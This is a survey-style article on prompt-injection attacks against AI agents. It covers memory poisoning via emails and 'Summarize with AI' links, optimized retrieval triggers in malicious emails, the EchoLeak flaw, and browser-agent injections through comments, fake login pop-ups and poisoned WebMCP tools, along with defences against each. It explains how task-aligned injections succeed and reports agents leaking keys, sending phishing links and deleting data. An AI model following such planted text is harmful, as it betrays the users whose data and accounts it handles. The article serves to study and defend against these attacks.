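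Differences between models partly reflect the software around them. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. The researchers also repeated some successful attacks on the public web interfaces, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Since they chose attacks that had already worked, this confirms that the attack is possible on real products but doesn't show how often it would succeed. None of the figures include the chance that a user gives the assistant the malicious document.

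An agent that handles incoming mail by itself removes that obstacle. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticizes AgentPoison and MINJA for requiring access to the memory or the agent. In its attack, GhostWriter, the attacker only sends an email, perhaps claiming that a colleague's address has changed. Across five agent designs, about 98% of the attacks got the false information into memory. When the user later made a relevant request, about 60% took effect, for instance by sending the colleague's mail to the attacker.

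Both studies used later requests that suited the attack, whereas a real agent does many other things in between. Yang and colleagues added malicious text to a single tool result and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna. The systems stored at least part of the text in 61–99% of runs and retrieved it in 33–90% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 8–21% of those tasks. Optimizing the text for each memory system raised the last figure to 9–46%.

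The optimized text had much less effect when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several domains. The agent then followed it in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even so, one system took at least one harmful action in 45% of runs. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may also save a record of what it did, which creates another copy of the poisoned memory. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems.

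### Four ways for outside text to become memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which an agent writes to its memory, and tests attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. The last two columns show how often the attacks got malicious content stored:

| What starts the write | What the agent saves | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
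| An explicit instruction to remember something | What the instruction says | 18–68% | 43–76% |
| A standing rule, such as saving anything relevant | What the model thinks fits the rule | 8–32% | 65–73% |
| A full context window or the end of a session | A summary of the session | 45% | 85% |
| A finished task that looks reusable | A procedure for repeating it | Not supported | 58% |

An attacker can use the last three channels without telling the agent to remember anything. A false statement about company policy may be enough if the agent has a vague rule to save useful facts. Repeating a claim across several inputs makes it more likely to survive summarizing. A poisoned procedure is especially harmful because the agent follows it step by step and may later build improvements on it.

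HERMES saves content to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw has to search for a memory before using it. Averaged across attack types, HERMES stored and later used malicious content in about 43% of attempts, compared with about 5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for storage alone, which was 67% for HERMES and 34% for OpenClaw. They ran both agents on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and for email, Slack and web pages they supplied the malicious text directly instead of having the agent fetch it.

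The study excludes attackers who can edit the memory, change the system prompt, act as the user or know which model the agent runs on. It also excludes memories that several users share. Its threat model therefore excludes AgentPoison, MINJA and the attack by Patlan and colleagues.

### Memory instructions in "Summarize with AI" links

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants, using a method that the study by Dash and colleagues also excludes. Microsoft (2026), in a report on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to influence an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the companies' websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember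 the company as a trusted source.

The assistant receives this text as the user's own message, so the attacker doesn't have to pass off outside content as an instruction, but the user does have to click. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance, and some used freely available tools made for the purpose.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reported behaviour in its own Copilot. The report is good evidence that companies want to influence what assistants remember, but it doesn't show how many users' assistants they have influenced.

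### Defending memory writes

Access controls on storage would stop the attackers in AgentPoison and in Patlan and colleagues' study, and giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA. Neither defense helps when the agent itself saves something from a document, so the operator has to control what the agent writes to memory.

Scanning inputs for malicious instructions catches only some attacks. The best of four prompt-injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with explicit commands or other obvious patterns, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect MINJA's malicious requests. With a prompt written for the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests in one database but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping requests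 and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests to the medical agent.

Pulipaka and colleagues instead told the assistant not to form memories from outside content, and marked that content as untrusted. Against an attacker who adapted to this defence, false memories about preferences or beliefs got through at most 3% of the time on four of the six models, but 26% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 56% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Another set of instructions, refined by an automated search, held the original attack to 6% on Kimi K2.6, but the adapted attack reached 65%. A defence tested only against a fixed attack may therefore look much better than it is.

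Torres and colleagues combine a stricter policy on what to save with a check on every memory the agent retrieves, and report that this greatly reduced GhostWriter's success with little loss of usefulness. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried giving each memory a trust score, but found the threshold hard to set because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so the agent can give less weight to memories from a stranger's email. This would help least against prefilled links, because the record would list the user as the source. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize, which works only if the assistant makes those memories visible and the user remembers to look.

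## One malicious email in a searchable mailbox

Anyone who knows a user's email address can, with little effort, add text to a mailbox that the user's AI assistant searches. Getting the assistant to retrieve that text is harder, because the attacker can't see the competing messages or decide what the user asks. Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) treat retrieval as the main obstacle to indirect prompt injection and test whether a single email can overcome it.

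### Tests that assume the agent finds the text

Chang and colleagues criticize the shortcut of having the user ask about the "latest email". They cite *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, as an example. *AgentDojo* simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks with various attacker goals to make 629 test cases.

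The criticism is only partly fair. AgentDojo's example tasks include counting the appointments on a certain day and paying a particular bill, neither of which involves a latest email, and the agent has to choose and call its own tools. But AgentDojo looks up which tools a task requires and places the malicious text in their output, so an agent that does the task properly will read it. The attack's 48% success rate against GPT-4o therefore mostly measures how often the agent follows malicious text it has read. This is reasonable for some tasks. An agent that has to pay a named bill will open that bill, so what matters is who could have written it. When the agent answers a question by searching, however, the attacker's main difficulty is getting the malicious text retrieved, and AgentDojo doesn't test that.

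*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. On two of the four levels, the user asked for a summary of the most recent emails, which always included the attacker's. This is exactly the setup that Chang and colleagues criticize. The other two levels included retrieval, with a search returning the ten emails most relevant to a topic that the participants knew.

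In the contest's first phase, the attacker's email reached the model in 362,000 of 371,000 submissions. Fewer than 1% of submissions also got past the defences and made the assistant send the required message. Retrieval was easier than these later steps, but the participants knew the topic, and their emails competed with only a small set of synthetic ones.

### The trigger fragment and the attack fragment

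Chang and colleagues divide the malicious text into two parts. The attack fragment, a, contains the instructions for the agent. The trigger fragment, x, is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that serves only to get the text retrieved. PoisonedRAG makes a similar division but uses the user's question as the retrieval part. For a query q, the malicious text reaches the top K if

sim(E(q), E(x ⊕ a)) > s_K(q),

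where E is the embedding model and s_K(q) is the similarity between the query and the K-th best clean document.

Suppose K is 5 and the five best legitimate emails score 0.84, 0.81, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. A malicious email that scores 0.77 replaces the fifth and reaches the model, but one that scores 0.75 has no effect.

The attacker can't calculate this threshold without reading the mailbox, so the best strategy is to make the similarity as high as possible. The attacker needs only a good trigger, which helps because finding the best one is impractical. Chang and colleagues prove that even for a simplified embedding model, deciding whether a short trigger can reach a given threshold is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

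To find one, they adapt an established technique called the cross-entropy method. A program draws many random token sequences and uses the embedding model to measure how close each one brings the text to the query. In each new round, it makes the tokens from the previous round's best sequences more likely to be drawn. This black-box search needs only the numbers that the embedding model returns to any paying customer.

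One search takes up to 150,000 requests to the embedding model. It costs about $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's cheaper models, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's more expensive model. At the lower price, preparing for 100 likely questions would cost an attacker about $21.

### Competition from relevant documents

Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 public corpora, with 100 queries per corpus and one malicious text per query. Without a trigger, the malicious text never reached the top five in any corpus. With one, the results depended on its length. The table shows five of the corpora:

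| Corpus | Documents | Retrieved with 3 tokens | With 5 tokens | With 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 million | 8% | 35% | 74% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 10% | 62% | 99.8% |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 88% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58,000 | 32% | 73% | 98% |
| Average of all 11 | | 28% | 63% | 94% |

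The attack's success depended on how closely the clean documents matched the query, and larger corpora were not consistently harder to attack. Chang and colleagues measure this match by the similarity of the fifth-best clean document to the query. It averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection, where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. The fifth-best similarity is high only if at least five documents match the query closely, however many irrelevant ones the corpus contains. In a mailbox, the easiest questions to attack are therefore those that few genuine emails address.

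In their abstract, Chang and colleagues report near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models, but this combines two separate tests. They ran all 11 benchmarks on a single embedding model and compared the eight models only on FiQA, where the models retrieved the malicious text for 90–100% of queries. They don't report how OpenAI's model, for example, performs on a harder benchmark such as MS MARCO.

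### From a retrieved email to a leaked key

Chang and colleagues tested agents on one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real company emails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions based on the employee's messages, such as "What is the process for deal checkout and broker confirmation?" The researchers added one malicious email for each question. The agent could search the mailbox, list contacts, send emails and run Python programs.

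The most effective version of the attack put both the trigger and a copy of the user's question in the email. Its success rates over five repetitions were:

| Attacker's goal | Agents | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | One | 16% | 4% |
| Add a phishing link to an email the agent writes | One | 84% | 74% |
| Make that email carry the attack on to its recipient | One | 18% | 64% |
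| Send a phishing link to every contact | One | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that leaks a private login key | One | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of program | Several | 80% | 36% |

The abstract gives the success rate for stealing keys with GPT-4o as "over 80%", but the results show 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Without the copied question, the rate fell to 72%. These figures apply only to a system of several cooperating agents. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the program.

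Chang and colleagues suggest that the division of labour explains the difference. In Magentic-One, the multi-agent system they used, a coordinating agent reads the search results and assigns work to specialists. When the user asked for a summary of emails on a topic, the coordinator told the coding agent to run the attacker's program. The coding agent never saw the malicious email or the user's request, so the instruction seemed to come from a trusted agent.

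The test used a dummy key, and the program sent it to an address on the same computer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a company's firewall would have stopped the data from leaving.

The optimized trigger also mattered less than the paper's emphasis on retrieval suggests. In the key-stealing tests, an email that copied the user's question, with no trigger, also reached the top five every time. Copying the question was unreliable only when the attacker wanted to spread a phishing link through the agent's own emails. In that case, it got the malicious email retrieved 56% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 100% for the trigger.

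In the multi-agent test, the copied question led to a leaked key 56% of the time, compared with 80% with the trigger added. Both emails were always retrieved, so the gap must have arisen after retrieval. Chang and colleagues think an agent is more likely to act on an email that closely matches its query. The trigger helps retrieval more clearly on ArguAna, a corpus of debate arguments, where copying the query worked only about 20% of the time and a ten-token trigger worked 78% of the time.

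### What the attacker still has to know

Chang and colleagues optimized each email for a question that a language model had written after reading the mailbox. An outsider without access to the mailbox would struggle to guess that an energy trader will ask about broker fee adjustments. A colleague, supplier or former employee might know, and some questions, such as how to claim travel expenses, come up in almost any company.

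The attacker doesn't need the exact wording, however. In one run, the agent shortened a question about the number and types of deal discrepancies to a search for "deal discrepancies" and still found the malicious email. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a query an attacker must know. The study planted five documents per query in a corpus of scientific abstracts and checked whether any reached the top ten. On longer queries, which averaged about 11 meaningful words, knowing two random words was enough 39.5% of the time, and knowing four was enough 89.5% of the time. Knowing the topic and some of its vocabulary may therefore be enough, at least for an attacker who can add several documents.

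A trigger made for one embedding model may not work on another. Chang and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight models on FiQA. When the attacker's model differed from the target's, the retrieval rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 61%. Targets in Alibaba's Qwen family were the most vulnerable, at 60–100%. Triggers made for other models worked at most 30% of the time against OpenAI's model. Triggers made for OpenAI's model reached at least 60% on every other model except Contriever, an older open model, where they reached 20%. The percentages for individual pairings are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each is based on few queries.

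OpenAI's model is also sensitive to where the trigger appears. A trigger optimized for the start of the text worked 80% of the time there, but almost never when moved 20 tokens later. A mail system that indexes the sender and subject before the body could therefore weaken the attack by accident. An attacker who knew the layout could optimize the trigger for its actual position. Optimizing for the end of the text restored retrieval to 60% for a trigger placed there.

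Chang and colleagues ranked documents by vector similarity alone in all their tests. Many real systems use hybrid search, which adds a score for matching keywords, or a reranker, a second model that reorders the top results. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither.

Keyword matching might stop a trigger made of loosely related words. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) studied a different attack, in which two planted documents must be retrieved together. In a search over about 68,000 posts from a security forum, both documents reached the top five in 38% of 50 attempts with vector search and in none with hybrid search.

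Thornton then optimized the documents for both scores, and hybrid search returned them in all 25 attempts. The reported success rate for this stronger attack is only 20–44%, because Thornton also requires the documents to stay out of the results for harmless queries. Someone sending a malicious email may not care about that. However, the second test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the documents had fewer posts to outrank.

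An attacker can easily match the keywords in a user's question by copying it. Sung and colleagues found that hybrid search still returned at least one of five such copies for 91–100% of queries, although its semantic component used an older technique than modern embedding models. Chang and colleagues' strongest email contains the question as well as the trigger, so hybrid search alone might not keep it out of the results.

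GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer language models resist planted instructions better. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks, of which 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody adapted these attacks to the newer models, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Retrieval of the malicious email depends on the embedding model and the competing emails, so a stronger language model does nothing to prevent it.

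Chang and colleagues added the malicious emails to the mailbox themselves. A real attacker's email would first have to get past the spam filter, which might flag a string of unrelated words followed by urgent commands.

### Defences at the search stage and after it

Chang and colleagues tested three ways to keep the malicious text out of the results. In the first, the system rewords the user's query before searching. On most corpora this lowered retrieval of the malicious text by less than 10 percentage points, but on TREC-COVID retrieval fell to about 44%. An attacker who optimized the trigger for several wordings at once reversed the drop. The rewordings stayed close to the original query, so this test doesn't show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong question.

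The second defence filters out text with high perplexity. On FiQA, malicious texts averaged 154 and clean documents 47, but a trivial change to the malicious text lowered its score to 14 without making it harder to retrieve. A filter that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught this version, though the researchers didn't try one.

The third defence tries to destroy the trigger by replacing random tokens in each document with a placeholder. Masking ten tokens had no effect on FiQA. Masking the trigger itself reduced retrieval, but a defender wouldn't know which tokens to mask, because many are ordinary words such as "business".

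Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that contain too many of the query's words. This removed documents that copied the whole query, but stricter versions of the filter can also discard much of the legitimate evidence, because a good answer naturally shares words with the question.

Other defences aim to limit what an agent can do after it reads a malicious email. In AgentDojo, only 7.5% of attacks succeeded against an agent that chose its tools before reading any outside text. An agent asked to summarize emails doesn't need to run programs, so choosing tools first should prevent the key theft described above. It wouldn't help when the user asks the agent to write and send an email, because the phishing attack uses the same tool. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap in 17% of their test cases.

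Separate detectors can help too. In LLMail-Inject, a language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, while Microsoft's text classifiers caught 60–68%. Many of the attacks read like ordinary work emails, which also contain requests. In the second phase, no participant defeated GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined.

### EchoLeak: a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

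A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files, shows what such an attack required in a real product. Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. The firm published the details that June, after Microsoft fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

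An outsider could have used EchoLeak to extract company data by sending one email, without logging in. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack chained ways around several safeguards, including Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and its redaction of links. Besides a retrievable email, the attack needed every safeguard between that email and the outside world to fail.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, showed that a single email could compromise a widely sold assistant. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The case doesn't show how often ordinary questions would have retrieved such an email.

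Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, attributes the flaw to the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. He had seen this combination in about a dozen other products. The agents that leaked keys in Chang and colleagues' experiment had it too. A company can't stop strangers from emailing its staff, but it can restrict where the assistant sends data, which limits the damage even if the assistant retrieves a malicious email and follows its instructions.

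## Comments, reviews and ads on pages an agent visits

A browser agent opens web pages, clicks, types and submits forms for its user. If the user asks it to answer a forum post, it opens that post and may read the comments below. An attacker who wrote one of those comments doesn't need it to rank highly in a similarity search, because the user's task brings the agent to the page. However, the attacker usually controls only a small part of the page, and the comment still has to reach the model.

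### Comments on a test website

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can post comments or reviews on a legitimate site, place ads through an ad network, or alter user-written material such as shared documents. The attacker can't change the agent's code or the user's request, or see the agent's reasoning.

The four agents tested had different access to the user's data. Do Browser is an extension in the user's own browser, so it has access to every account the user is logged in to. Browser Use opens a fresh browser on the user's computer and can read local files. OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator run on remote machines, although Operator can keep logins between sessions.

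The researchers built a travel site called City-Explorer, posted malicious comments and images on it, and asked the agents to summarize or analyze the page. Do Browser joined the attacker's video call with the camera on, sent a stored Facebook password to the attacker, and posted a confession of theft on Twitter. Browser Use uploaded a system file. OpenOperator reloaded the page until it crashed, and Operator summarized New York instead of the page's content. The paper lists nine types of harm and describes demonstrations of seven.

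The headline success rate of 80–100% comes from a separate test of Browser Use alone. The test used models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials per combination. Attacks meant to stall the agent or send it to another site succeeded 90–100% of the time. Attacks meant to steal files or post on social media succeeded 80–100% of the time, but sometimes only after the researchers reworded the text for a particular model.

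These rates don't carry over to Operator, which often asked the user for confirmation. It was much easier to make Operator post an unwanted comment when the user had said they would be away and wanted the task handled "end-to-end". The attacks also appeared on the researchers' own site, on a page the user had told the agent to read. The paper's threat model includes ads, but its demonstrations don't use any.

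### Starting an attack and finishing it

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for giving the attacker too much control of the page. Someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page, for example, can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. WASP uses copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. Its attacker can write posts, comments and issues (bug reports or requests), as any user could, but can't add pop-ups, change the layout or edit other people's text.

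The benchmark combines 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the victim's email address, with simple user tasks such as upvoting a post. Each model faced 84 tests. A language model judged from the agent's log whether the agent had begun to follow the attacker's instructions, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached on the site.

| Model | Began to follow the injection | Completed the attacker's goal |
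|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |

Every model in the table had some protection, either a warning in its prompt or training to rank web content below the user's request. Agents still started on the attacker's task, but they usually failed to finish it because they clicked the wrong element or drifted back to the original task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". It protected users least with o1, which did best on ordinary web tasks and also completed the most attacks. Agents have become far more capable since, so users can no longer rely on these failures.

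WASP restricts what the attacker can write, but each test begins by sending the agent to the page with the injection. Its rates, like those in *Mind the Web*, therefore measure only adoption.

### Why helpful-looking text works

Shapira and colleagues call their technique task-aligned injection. The attacker disguises the comment as a site notice or a tip, for instance that the page is out of date and a fuller version is available elsewhere. The comment contains no command for the agent to ignore its instructions.

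A task-aligned injection disguises an instruction as information about the site, such as a notice that the page has moved. At each step, the agent gives the model the user's task and the current page, and the model chooses the action that seems to advance the task. The notice is effective because it doesn't conflict with the task, as an unrelated command would, and because honest websites publish such notices too. The agent also can't disregard all directions on a page, since it needs some of them to get through a form or a checkout.

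Shapira and colleagues didn't test an unrelated command for comparison, so their success rates don't show how much the wording contributed. But they noticed that Operator raised fewer warnings when a comment recommended something than when it gave an order.

WASP partly measures how much it helps an attacker to name the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues wrote two versions of their injections. Both described a detour as necessary to complete the task, but only one named the user's actual task. When the task was named, GPT-4o began to follow the attacker in 23% of tests, up from 7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 50%, up from 32%. A commenter can often guess the task from the page, because an agent that opens a forum post has probably come to read it, answer it or vote on it.

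Planted instructions that are worded to sound helpful can still work on models from 2026. The security company Reco describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 was preparing a sales follow-up and read a planted note in the customer data. The model then looked up a deal unrelated to the user's request and gave the note's pretext as its own reason. This is a single example from a security vendor, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this.

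Automatic detectors have the same weakness. In *WAInjectBench*, a 2025 benchmark of detectors for web agents, they performed well against explicit attacks but struggled with subtle ones. Shapira and colleagues propose a second model that receives only the user's task and the agent's next action, so a comment on the page can't manipulate it. They haven't tested the idea.

### Automated search for places to write

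In both studies, people decided where to put the malicious text. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. The system runs the agent on the user's ordinary task and records the page elements the agent encounters. It ranks them by how visible they are to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to write there and how much text would fit. It then puts a placeholder in the top-ranked element and runs the task again to find where the placeholder enters the model's input. Language models write the malicious text to suit that context.

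When an attack fails, the system checks why. If the agent read the text but ignored it, the system rewrites the text. If the text never reached the model or was cut off, the system tries another place on the page.

The researchers tested copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. On all three sites with user posts, attacks were most effective in replies and comments. New forum posts mostly failed because the busy feed buried them before the agent saw them. A reply to a post that the agent has to open avoids this problem.

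The paper reports 44 distinct attacks, but that is also the number of successful runs in its main results, out of 100. With GPT-4o running Browser Use, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. In one attack, a reply to a classified ad made the agent log in to a separate database tool with stored credentials and delete a table of orders.

The most reliable attack on GPT-4o got the agent to enter the user's forum password on a fake verification page. It succeeded in four of five runs, even though the model had hesitated when told directly to leak the password. This again suggests that agents are more likely to take a harmful action when it is presented as part of the task.

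In a direct comparison, MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and WASP's fixed template in 6 of 30. The comparison favours MUZZLE because Syros and colleagues chose goals for which they had already found a working attack. None of the agents they tested had dedicated defences against prompt injection.

An attacker needs only an ordinary user account to post the text, but has to know a lot to write it. The attacker runs a copy of the agent on a task the victim is likely to give it and records the agent's exchanges with the model. This is easy for a common task on a public page and much harder for a private project.

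### A fake login on a cloned page

In *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls the whole page but doesn't know the user's task, the agent or the model. The attacker clones a real web page and adds a pop-up claiming that the visitor has to log in to continue. The pop-up leads to a login page that the attacker also controls.

To write a convincing pop-up, a language model summarizes the page and guesses what visitors might want to do there. The system then tests the text on two other models, one of which is reminded to avoid suspicious instructions. It accepts the text if both models would go to the login and revises it otherwise.

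Guo and colleagues cloned 80 pages and ran 1,175 tasks with Browser Use on four models. On average, the agent clicked the fake login in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. Three agent designs running on GPT-4o leaked information in 68–89% of tasks. Every page worked within nine attempts against Browser Use on all four models. Most of the tasks presumably needed no login, since they involved things like finding or comparing information.

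These rates are far above WASP's completion rates, partly because filling in a login form takes fewer steps than reconfiguring a software project. The attacker also has much more access. A commenter on the real site can't open a pop-up, and the owner of a cloned site first has to lure the agent there, which the experiment doesn't measure.

The experiment also gave the agent the sensitive information in the task background. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the genuine domain would not have entered them on the clone. LoginTrap therefore shows that an attacker does not need to know the task, but only if they control the page.

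### Commenters, advertisers and scripts

Several outsiders can contribute to the same page, with very different powers. A commenter controls some text and perhaps an image. An advertiser often gets a frame, a small web page embedded in the larger one. The browser's same-origin policy prevents code from one site from reading another site's data, so an ad's code normally can't read the page around its frame.

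An agent can undermine this separation because it reads content from many sites and can act on all of them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read another site's data. An advertiser might therefore be able to use the agent to get data that the browser prevents the ad's own code from reading.

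A third-party script can do more than an ad in a frame because the browser runs it as part of the page. Many sites load such scripts from outside companies, for advertising or other functions. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what a compromised script could do to an agent on a site that uses WebMCP, a new protocol that lets websites offer tools, such as a checkout function, directly to agents. A malicious script can replace one of these tools, or add another and describe it as a required step.

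The tests covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including a purchase and a driver update. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server.

| What the script does | Attack success, average | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a genuine tool during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Registers a fake tool before the genuine one | 100% | 17% |
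| Describes an extra tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Hides that description in a very long text | 36% | 85% |
| Combines a fake tool with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a tool worked almost every time but usually broke the user's task, which might alert the user. Lee and colleagues attribute the broken tasks to their own test tools and expect that a careful attacker could return normal-looking results. Adding a tool was less reliable but left most tasks intact. It never worked on any model when the extra tool had a neutral name and description, so here too the attack depended on the claim that the tool belonged to the task.

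Some of the more detailed results are hard to reconcile. Labelling a malicious tool "read-only" was enough to make an attack succeed 87% of the time in a test on one task, but a similar attack succeeded only 6% of the time on average across all four tasks.

A compromised script can already read the page and much of what the user types there, so Evtimov and colleagues' objection about checkout forms partly applies. The malicious tool also gives the attacker access to information the agent brings from elsewhere, such as the results of earlier steps.

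Two defences reduced data theft to zero in these tests, although the agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts. One rejected any tool that reused an existing name but came from a different source, and the other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. Lee and colleagues simulated these checks outside the browser, and they tested a software stand-in for WebMCP instead of Chrome's own implementation. Building the checks into a browser would require tracking which script registered each tool, because a browser normally treats a page's scripts as belonging to the same site.

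### Whether the text survives until the agent reads it

None of these experiments included a human moderator. Shapira and colleagues ran their own site, and the WASP and MUZZLE tests used isolated copies of real sites. WASP's injections use capital letters to convey urgency, so a moderator would probably delete them quickly. A polite notice about an updated page might stay up longer. The tests also don't show how often site users post injections.

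Moderation may also come too late. In MUZZLE's code-hosting task, the user asks the agent to deal with the issues in their own project. The user is the person most likely to delete a malicious comment, but the agent may read it first.

Websites can also block text automatically, for instance by limiting the length of comments or filtering links. MUZZLE's results don't fully account for this, because an agent posing as an ordinary user posted the placeholder through the site's interface, but the system then wrote the final attack directly into the site's database.

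The agent's own software also removes some text. Agents that read a page's code miss words inside images, while agents that work from screenshots can read those words but may miss text that is off screen. In WASP, Claude worked from screenshots and sometimes followed a malicious link but didn't go on to do what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the screenshots may not have shown the full instructions.

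A program that extracts only the main article would remove a malicious comment before it reached the model. This would suit an agent that summarizes news, but an agent that must answer comments or compare reviews needs the text that strangers wrote. Extraction therefore helps least with the tasks that the WASP and MUZZLE attacks rely on.

### The laboratories' latest figures

Anthropic's recent models do much better in the company's own tests than the older models did in these studies. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and representative, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% (the 95% upper limit). In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the newer model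 performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported.

Some attacks still succeed in broader tests that aren't specific to browsers. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, which means the defence failed in about 2.9% of cases.

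The attackers in such tests have some advantages over a real commenter. Anthropic says it tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to be effective. A commenter may get only one attempt before a moderator or the user notices. The tests also appear to measure only what happens after the agent encounters the malicious text.

In other ways, these results may be too favourable. An attacker can invent a technique that isn't in the test set. Anthropic has reported results for its browser extension with and without additional safeguards, which other developers' agents may lack even if they run on the same model. The headline rates don't show how much of each page the attacker controlled. A model that ignores malicious comments may still call a tool that a compromised script has replaced. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded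 every time against Claude Opus 4.6.

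## Generative engine optimization: rewriting a page the engine already reads

A page's owner controls the whole page and has no moderator to get past, unlike a commenter, who controls only a small part of someone else's page. Many owners now use this control to influence generative engines, the AI search services that write an answer from retrieved pages. This is called generative engine optimization (GEO), and it grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), which tries to raise a page in a list of links. Businesses practise GEO openly, and most of it is legal. Most studies of GEO start with a page that the engine has already received.

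### Where optimization becomes manipulation

A hotel that states its prices clearly and a hotel that invents guest reviews are both changing text to win a recommendation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) proposes four tests for telling them apart. The facts on the page must stay true, and its statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The text must inform readers without giving hidden commands to a model. The owner must disclose any commercial interest and not invent faults in competitors. Invented reviews fail these tests and also break consumer law in many countries.

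Google makes a similar distinction in its spam policy, which covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added this wording in May 2026, extending its existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

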